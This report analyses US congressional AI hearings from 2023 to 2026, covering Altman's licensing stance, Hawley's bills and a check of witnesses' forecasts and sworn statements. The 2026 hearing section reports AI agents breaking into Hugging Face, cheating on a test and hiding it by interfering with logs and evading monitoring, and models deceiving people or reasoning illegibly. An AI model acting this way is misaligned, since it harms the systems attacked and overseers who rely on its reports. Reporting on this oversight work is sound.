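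In June 2026, Altman urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said this outside a hearing, although the headline suggests testimony. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with what he said in Washington, and there is no recording to check. Its account is more believable because it fits what he told Cruz in public.

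Altman's views on the government's role moved in more than one direction. In May 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, asked him and three other witnesses whether NIST, the federal measurement agency, needed to set standards. The other three said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." A year later he wanted the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to have more money for testing, as well as experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons. He has supported testing throughout, but by June 2026 he no longer wanted the government to have the power to stop a release.

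### Whom would a licence have helped?

Some critics said in 2023 that Altman's proposal would serve OpenAI. Getting a licence takes lawyers, testing staff and time, which a leading company has and a new competitor may lack. At the May hearing, Josh Hawley told Altman that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" (The exchange is on techyes, a site that seems to have copied a news report, so the printed record is the safer source.) Marcus also warned that day that heavy rules could keep small companies out while changing little else.

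Altman told the senators that regulatory pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that a rule shouldn't impose costs that only a company like his could bear. A capability threshold would exempt most small developers, but a company trying to overtake OpenAI would have to cross it and pay the full cost of compliance with less revenue. The number of companies exempted would depend on where Congress set the threshold, which Altman did not specify.

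Altman's later position is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that he wanted licensing because it protected established companies. If that were his reason, he should have wanted it more as OpenAI grew. But by May 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 500 million users a week, he was arguing against prior approval.

A self-interested company could win goodwill by asking for strict rules while they are a distant prospect, then oppose them when they get closer. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported in September that OpenAI was the company most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry police itself. But a sincere change of mind would also explain most of this,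 and if both support for licensing and opposition to it count as proof of self-interest, no evidence could refute the claim.

The defence that Altman was protecting small companies has also become weaker. If they were his main concern, he could have told Cruz that approval was fine above a high threshold. When Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe, Altman gave the example of OpenAI, a large company, whose products reach European users late because of a long process before release. Neither Cruz nor Schatz reminded him of his 2023 proposal, so the transcript of those exchanges doesn't show whether he would still accept licensing for only the most powerful models.

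Kokotajlo offered the Senate a way to tell real restraint from self-serving talk. He said that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all agreed on a need to "pace the frontier", and that if they meant it, progress towards automated AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic would visibly slow. The test's strength is that it is based on what companies do. But outsiders would need the companies' internal figures to apply it, and progress could also slow for technical reasons.

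### Hawley from 2023 to 2026

Hawley has sponsored bills, which are better evidence of a senator's beliefs than questions at hearings. Staff can write a question overnight, and the senator can forget it by the next hearing. A bill takes much more work, commits its sponsor to a remedy in writing, and gives opponents something to quote. Sponsoring one still doesn't prove belief, since most bills never get a vote and their sponsors know it.

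| Date | Hawley's role | Harms named | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senior Republican, Judiciary subcommittee | Manipulated voters, lost jobs, loss of privacy | Lawsuits |
| July 2023 | The same | Harm to workers, children, consumers and national security | A bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230 |
| September 2023 | The same | Harm to children, consumers and national security | A framework, written with Blumenthal, that included licences from an independent body |
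| September 2025 | Chair, Judiciary crime subcommittee | Harm to children from chatbots; loss of control, in a bill | Government testing of advanced AI |
| September 2026 | Chair, Homeland Security disaster subcommittee | AI agents that shut down a hospital or a bank | Liability for reckless design |

The four priorities in the July 2023 row come from the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here*, which also calls the Section 230 bill the Senate's first bipartisan attempt to put safeguards around AI. Sen. Josh Hawley was still working on one of those priorities two years later. His office's *ICYMI* (2025) describes a hearing where parents testified about what chatbots had done to their children. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) reports that Blumenthal told the same hearing that the Section 230 bill might not be enough, and asked for tests before release.

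Later that month the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Roll Call, it would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face can't be the reason for that clause, because it happened about ten months later. Blumenthal could be the reason, since he had talked about human extinction since 2023. Hawley didn't include extinction when he listed AI's harms that year, but the bill's definition also covers damage to competition and to "healthy labor markets", so he could support it for reasons he already had in 2023.

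In September 2026 Hawley began to cite existential risk himself. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that he used recent warnings about it to support his inquiry. In the letter to Altman that Axios obtained, he wrote that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI", which is a claim about experts. Speaking for himself at the hearing three weeks later, he talked about an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room or stops people from getting their money. The record shows that he found the warnings useful, but it doesn't show how far he believes them.

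Hawley's willingness to oppose his own party is stronger evidence that he wants binding rules. On 29 September Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, met AI executives, who signed a set of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Hawley announced his liability bill the same day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he and Blumenthal had already been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Asking for a vote is politically riskier for a senator than introducing a bill, because it puts the party's leaders in a difficult position.

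His preferred remedy has changed least. In 2023 he wanted people to be able to sue AI companies, and in 2026 he still did. He has sometimes added a testing programme or a licensing body, even though he had warned Altman that agencies get captured by the industries they regulate.

### The hearing of 30 September 2026

The official hearing page, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), has the witnesses' written testimony but no transcript. Liu and Roll Call quote different parts of the questioning, so a full count of the questions, like the one for 2023, would require the video.

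Hawley mainly asked why companies shouldn't simply pay for the damage their agents do. His planned bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal penalties for hacking to both. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the panel that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which makes little sense for an autonomous program. He recommended strict liability when an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure.

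Strict liability goes further than the recklessness standard in Hawley's bill. To prove recklessness, a victim has to show that the company knew about a serious danger and ignored it. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the company's agent did the damage. The difference matters most when an AI does something its developer didn't foresee, which was the subject of the hearing. In 2023, Altman had warned the Senate that strict liability could make companies heavily restrict their products.

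Kim asked about incidents that companies' agents cause but the companies never report. There may be many of these, so lawmakers can't tell how common incidents are. He also said there was a growing understanding that Congress couldn't rely on voluntary commitments, because they might turn out to be "empty declarations".

Chris Painter, the president of METR, supplied the most detailed facts. In his written testimony, Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, said that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed". He told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. (Kokotajlo, on the same panel, put the attackers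 at about a thousand.)

Painter also said that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Blumenthal's letter to Altman had accused the agents of evading monitoring. Painter's account is better evidence than the letter because METR had investigated and he was under oath. His account gives some support to the idea that AI systems may resist correction.

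Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that models already deceive people knowingly while pursuing other goals, and called recent incidents "warning shots". He wanted independent evaluators to test models throughout development, and developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people couldn't follow. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. He said they could train another model to translate, but that this would be brittle.

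Kurt Gaudette of Dragos warned that AI was making known attacks on industrial equipment faster and easier, though it wasn't inventing new ones. He said many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their own networks. This is a misuse problem, and none of the proposals for controlling rogue agents would do much about it.

The senators split over China, but not strictly along party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could put the US at a disadvantage. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China wouldn't pause if America did. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

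Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that China will accept any risk, but a government that badly wants control can still build a system it can't control.

### Lawmakers' own fears

At hearings, lawmakers reveal their fears mostly through their questions. Members stated theirs more directly at a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report on the California Democrat's website, names eight members. James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons asked about fake pornography. Yassamin Ansari brought up AI's energy demand and its use in the war with Iran. Min feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress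 didn't deal with AI's effects.

Only Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, clearly raised the possibility of humanity ending. He asked whether anyone on the panel thought that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but still wanted the government to fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that without guardrails the house would be on fire in ten years, which could have meant almost any disaster. The report's headline mentions "fears of 'destruction'", which makes one member's question sound like a widely shared fear at the hearing.

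John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI might refuse to let the American military use lethal force because it judged this immoral. This is also a fear of AI that disobeys. The remedy would be a military AI that follows orders, but people who fear misuse want AI to refuse some orders.

Five months later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Gallego proposed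 a select committee.

Congressional leaders did much less. The House had four working days left before the election, and Johnson planned to use some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the chance of a safety law before November might be remote.

The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The member added that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Anonymity makes the quotation hard to check, but it also gave the member one less reason to hide their real view. The same member supported a select committee because it would save their staff from having to learn about AI, so counting the idea's supporters would overstate how many people were alarmed.

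### Did lawmakers' assumptions shift?

Lawmakers talk about catastrophe more than they used to. Only one of the 17 first questions in the Senate hearings of May and July 2023 raised it. In June 2025, four of the 14 House members who questioned Clark and Beall brought up AI that turns on people or escapes control. These counts don't measure quite the same thing. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi called the 2025 hearing unusual because part of it was a real discussion of the subject. The change therefore began before the Hugging Face break-in, though by 2026 the news gave every member a reason to bring the subject up.

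Cantwell is a better test, because she was the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee both times. In May 2025 she wanted standards for AI mainly so that American companies could move faster, just as common standards had helped the internet grow. In July 2026, just after the break-in, she said that the federal government had to lead the testing of the most powerful models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* quotes her as saying that "we have to go fast on" agreeing on the right layers of security. The break-in is the most likely reason her emphasis shifted from helping companies move faster to agreeing on security quickly, though she had worked on a bill about NIST's role well before it.

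Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican, is harder to classify. He told the June 2025 hearing that "we have to win this race". He later sponsored a bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would require AI developers to build in a "kill switch". Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes an AI Kill Switch Act, apparently the same bill, which would let federal authorities halt a model. That was in July, almost seven weeks before Coxon's warning. In September Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. He seems to hold all of these views, so any one of the quotations alone would misrepresent him.

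Other assumptions look much as they did in 2023. Ernst and Scott still treated competition with China as the main constraint, and Hawley still trusted lawsuits. The kill switch bill is based on the assumption that the switch would work, which the senators also took for granted when Russell proposed one in 2023.

There is stronger evidence that lawmakers changed what they worry about than that they changed their views on how AI causes harm or what would prevent it. Hawley and Cantwell are the most likely to have changed their views, because Hawley put loss of control into a bill before the incident that made the issue famous, and Cantwell changed her emphasis without changing committees. For most of the members who spoke up in September 2026, the only evidence is a few days of statements after alarming news, which is too little to tell a new belief from a reaction. Many Democrats promised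 to act in 2027 if they won a majority, and their votes then will be less likely to reflect a reaction to one week's news.

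## Checking forecasts and sworn statements against later events

Some lawmakers promised to act on AI in 2027, so voters will know when to check whether they did. Many witnesses also gave dates that allow their testimony to be checked, and some of those dates had passed by December 2026.

The first step in checking a claim is to restate it in one sentence, with the date the witness made it, any conditions and the deadline. When Amodei spoke on 25 July 2023 of two to three years, he meant the period from July 2025 to July 2026. The next step is to write down what would make the claim true and what would make it false, before looking anything up. So much has happened in AI since 2023 that someone who looks first will nearly always find an event that fits the verdict they wanted.

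The evidence to look for depends on the kind of claim. Later events settle a forecast, but not a statement of present fact, such as what a company is training today, because that was already true or false when the witness said it. They don't settle a statement of intent either, because a witness who planned not to do something and then did it may have changed their mind. A schedule or an email from the week of the hearing is better evidence of the plan than anything the company did afterwards.

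In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of May 2023, Altman told Hawley that OpenAI didn't have an advertising business. When Booker asked whether it ever would, Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never." OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Someone who quoted only the answer to Hawley could make this look like a broken promise, but that answer described OpenAI's business in 2023.

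### The forecasts so far

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: without safeguards, a substantial risk that AI could supply the missing steps of large biological attacks | July 2025 to July 2026 | Partly borne out; no known attack, but leading developers added safeguards |
| Amodei, July 2023: dangers from truly autonomous AI are more than two to three years away, perhaps not much more | None | Consistent so far; the Hugging Face break-in came at three years, on a small scale |
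| Marcus, May 2023: general AI in perhaps 50 years | 2073 | Open, but looks far too long |
| Marcus, May 2023: much more self-improvement in 2 years or 20 | 2025 to 2043 | Looks closer to 2 than to 20 |
| Lords committee, February 2024: AI catastrophe in the UK "not likely", existential disaster almost certainly not | February 2027 | Right so far |
| Saunders, September 2024: general AI plausible in as little as three years | September 2027 at the earliest | Open |
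| Clark, June 2025: someone could build "a country of geniuses in a data center" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Falling due; AI beats specialists in some fields, but not across most of them |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026: about a 50% chance that companies automate all of AI research | End of 2028 | Open |

Saunders said only that general AI was plausible within three years, so he won't have been wrong if September 2027 passes without it.

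Toner's timelines need even more care because they were other insiders' estimates. In Hendrix's transcript, she says she doesn't know how long there is to prepare. Before she spoke, Blumenthal had told the room that one to three years, the shortest of those estimates, was "the latest prediction" before the committee, which presented some insiders' view as a general forecast. Checking Toner's claim means finding out whether insiders believed these estimates in 2024. Saunders, who sat on the same panel, was one insider who found three years plausible.

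A single outcome can't prove Kokotajlo's 50% forecast wrong. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, takes the probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. Kokotajlo will score 0.25 either way, while someone who said 10% will score 0.01 if companies don't automate research and 0.81 if they do. One forecast is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, and you would need dozens to check whether the events they give a 50% chance happen about half the time.

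Deciding now what would count as automated research remains useful, because a company could announce that it had achieved this while its staff still chose the projects and threw out the bad results. A stricter test is whether progress would stay just as fast if every human researcher stopped work.

### Amodei on biology

Amodei's forecast was about what AI would be able to do, so the absence of an attack doesn't refute it. A fair test is whether careful testers found that the best models, with their safeguards off, gave substantial help to people without specialist training.

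The evidence built up roughly on Amodei's schedule. In September 2024 Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI's new system was the first to show steps towards this risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Amodei, though, had warned about many more people than experts. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. The international AI safety report of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, described several developers adding safeguards for the same reason.

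These companies were judging their own products, and Anthropic was in effect also judging its chief executive's forecast. The UK's AI Security Institute, which is more independent, reported in December 2025 that the best models gave better advice on fixing failed laboratory experiments than biologists with doctorates did.

Good advice may not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in mid-2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many completed the core tasks. Models have improved since then, so the result may be out of date, but it is the most direct test of the claim about novices.

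Amodei was right that this would become a serious concern for developers and governments within two to three years. His stronger claim, that AI might fill in *all* the missing pieces, was still unproven in early 2026. A company that says "We can't rule it out" has good reason to add safeguards but hasn't shown that the danger exists.

### Scoring a warning that people acted on

Amodei's forecast applied only if appropriate safeguards were missing, and the leading developers added some. The lack of an attack could therefore mean that the safeguards worked, that AI was never much help, or that hardly anyone tried.

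The fair approach is to check first whether the condition in Amodei's warning held. If it didn't, a year without the harm he warned of counts neither for nor against him. Crediting him with every such year would mean that no outcome could ever count against a warning. The reader can still check the earlier steps that don't depend on the condition. For example, developers often test a version of a model that hasn't learned to refuse requests, and those results bear directly on Amodei's claim about what models can do.

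Looking at places that went without the safeguard can also help test a warning. Before 2000, engineers spent years correcting computers that stored dates with two-digit years, and little went wrong on 1 January. Countries that had spent much less on repairs also had few serious failures. This suggests some of the warnings were exaggerated, although those countries benefited from software repaired elsewhere.

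Openly published models are the nearest equivalent for AI, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. No publicly known mass attack has followed. This is weak evidence against the most serious reading of the forecast, because open models have tended to trail the best closed ones by months and so have had any ability to help with such an attack only briefly. Company records of blocked requests would be better evidence, particularly if they showed how capable and determined the people making them were.

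### Marcus on planning and reasoning

Marcus was talking about jobs when he gave his figure of 50 years. He had just said that nobody knew whether the change would take 10 years or 100, and he introduced the number with "maybe let's say". It was closer to an illustration than a forecast, and anyone who quotes it as his considered prediction should include that qualifier.

He was firmer about the AI of the day. He said that in 20 years people would laugh at how unreliable it had been, and would remember that it "couldn't really do planning" and that its reasoning was limited. This was a fair description of GPT-4 in May 2023, but AI overcame these limits much faster than he implied. By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics. The agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test had worked together for days, cheated, and tried to cover it up, which takes planning. Unless progress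 stops very soon, 50 years will turn out to be far too long.

Marcus said that machines could so far improve themselves only modestly, and that much more self-improvement could come in 2 years or in 20. A forecast with such a wide range is unlikely to be wrong. Kokotajlo's testimony that AI writes almost all the code at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that the shorter estimate was more accurate, although people still manage the work.

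One of Marcus's warnings has held up well. He told Hirono that Auto-GPT, a program that let language models use the internet and access source code, "frightens me" because of the risk to cybersecurity. He wanted an outside agency to check such products before release. Three years later, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A commenter on *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* wrote that Marcus had been wrong on almost every prediction, but didn't list any. The post doesn't quote his warning about agents, though it came from the same hearing.

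### Saunders's gold medal

Saunders supported his forecast by stating as fact that OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning gold. The figures OpenAI had published a few days earlier were less impressive. A version of the model trained for programming ranked near the middle of the human contestants under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, and it passed the gold-medal score only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000.

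He had only a few minutes to speak and the figures were public, so he seems to have been simplifying rather than trying to deceive. Still, he overstated the 2024 result that OpenAI had reported. A later OpenAI system did reach the gold-medal standard within the normal limit in August 2025, so his example was a good guide to where AI was heading.

### Altman on GPT-4 and GPT-5

Near the end of the May 2023 hearing, Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause development for six months or longer. Altman's sworn reply contained three statements that a reader can check.

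Sam Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after finishing GPT-4's training to deploy it. The System Card he later sent to the senators gives August 2022 as the end of training, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. But Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing chatbot, opened to some users on 7 February, was already running on GPT-4. That was between five and just over six months after training ended, depending on the day in August. Altman's statement is true of OpenAI's own products, but doubtful if Microsoft's release of Bing counts as deployment.

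Altman also said, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5." This was a statement about the present, and no public evidence contradicts it. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, almost 27 months after the hearing. But the claim is hard to test because a company can name a model when it releases it. OpenAI could have been training a large successor to GPT-4 in May 2023 and later sold it under another name. Dated training records would show what the company was training at the time.

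Altman also said that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, a period that ended on 16 November 2023. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that he confirmed on 13 November that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. But a company can spend months designing a model and collecting data before it starts training, so his confirmation doesn't show that training had begun. Even an early start to training wouldn't show that OpenAI already planned it in May. Proving that would require a document from before the hearing with a starting date inside the six months.

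Another commenter observed that having no plans to do something is weaker than planning not to do it, and weaker still than committing not to. Hawley had asked about a pause and could easily have taken the answer as an assurance that one was happening anyway. But Altman went on to reject the idea, saying he saw no reason not to train a new model and preferred safety standards to a "calendar-clock pause". Nobody asked him to tell the committee if OpenAI's plans changed.

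### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

After hearing Altman's proposed reforms, Kennedy asked him, "You make a lot of money, do you?" Altman said no, and that he was paid enough for health insurance. He added that he had no equity in OpenAI. "Really?" Kennedy asked, and Altman said yes. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman replied that he was doing the job because he loved it.

There is no evidence that Altman directly held shares in OpenAI when he testified on 16 May 2023. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that investors were concerned about his lack of a stake and that the company might give him one, which would make little sense if he already had one.

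Altman did have an indirect interest in OpenAI. Y Combinator, which he used to run, had invested in the company, and he had money in one of the firm's funds. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reported that he said on 22 June, 37 days after the hearing, that he stood to gain only an "immaterial" amount this way. His written answers to Kennedy's questions bear the same date, so he could easily have told the senator too.

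Nobody has published the size of Altman's share, so it is impossible to check whether it was "immaterial". At the valuation Robison gives, even 0.1% of OpenAI would have been worth $27 million.

In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Altman confirmed that he had the interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the Senate answer to challenge Altman's truthfulness. In the exchange quoted by Powered by AI, Altman said he didn't mention the fund to the Senate, but that people understand what it means to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor.

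Molo had a point, since Kennedy plainly wanted to know whether Altman would get rich from OpenAI. But Molo was also being paid to make Altman look dishonest, and Tech Brew reports that Altman's lawyers accused him in a brief of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Tech Brew also wrote that Altman had told the Senate he had no equity stake when, "it now appears", he did. That account treats money in a fund as equity in a company the fund partly owns, and presents as news something Altman had said publicly three years earlier.

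Other holdings have come up since, and they are easy to confuse with equity in OpenAI:

- OpenAI told reporters that Altman once had a tiny share of a general fund run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm, and learned only later that the fund had some exposure to OpenAI. All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* notes that nobody has disclosed when he sold it, so he may or may not have held it in May 2023.
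- He legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had $175 million in commitments that month. OpenAI told Axios (2024) that putting it in his name was the quickest way to get started. The fund invested in other companies, so owning it doesn't contradict what he told Kennedy.
- A document shown at the trial listed his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. They were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). Some of that business may have come after the hearing.

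The largest of those stakes, $1.7 billion, was in the fusion company Helion. On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest. It cited reports that he had invested $375 million in Helion in 2021 and had since proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million, at a price that would have made Helion worth more than six times as much. The committee asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and related documents going back to 2015. The letter doesn't mention his Senate testimony, so calling the inquiry an investigation into whether he lied to Kennedy would be wrong.

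Altman's statement was literally true on the public evidence. But it didn't fully answer what Kennedy was trying to find out, because a chief executive can profit from a company's decisions without owning any of the company.

### When a false statement to Congress is a crime

Two federal laws cover most false testimony. A witness commits perjury by wilfully stating, under oath, something material that they don't believe to be true. A statement is material if it is capable of influencing the committee, whether or not it did. The false-statements law applies without an oath, but prosecutors must prove that the statement was materially false and that the witness made it knowingly and wilfully. An honest forecast that turns out wrong therefore breaks neither law. For Congress, the false-statements law covers certain administrative matters and any "investigation or review" under a committee's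 authority, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers a general hearing about future legislation. Either crime can bring up to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges, which for the May 2023 hearing means until May 2028.

A true but misleading answer to a committee is usually not perjury either. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a film producer testifying in a bankruptcy case whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true and the lawyer should have noticed that it didn't answer the question.

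On that reasoning, Altman's answer about equity is very unlikely to be perjury. The false-statements law also covers concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme, but prosecutors generally have to show that the witness had a duty to disclose it, and nobody had asked Altman about funds. A charge over GPT-5 would require proof that he knew, when he spoke, that training was under way or planned. Altman could answer Kennedy's "Really?" by repeating himself. A question about whether he would gain in any way, directly or through a fund, if OpenAI became more valuable would have made it much harder for him to give a true but incomplete answer.
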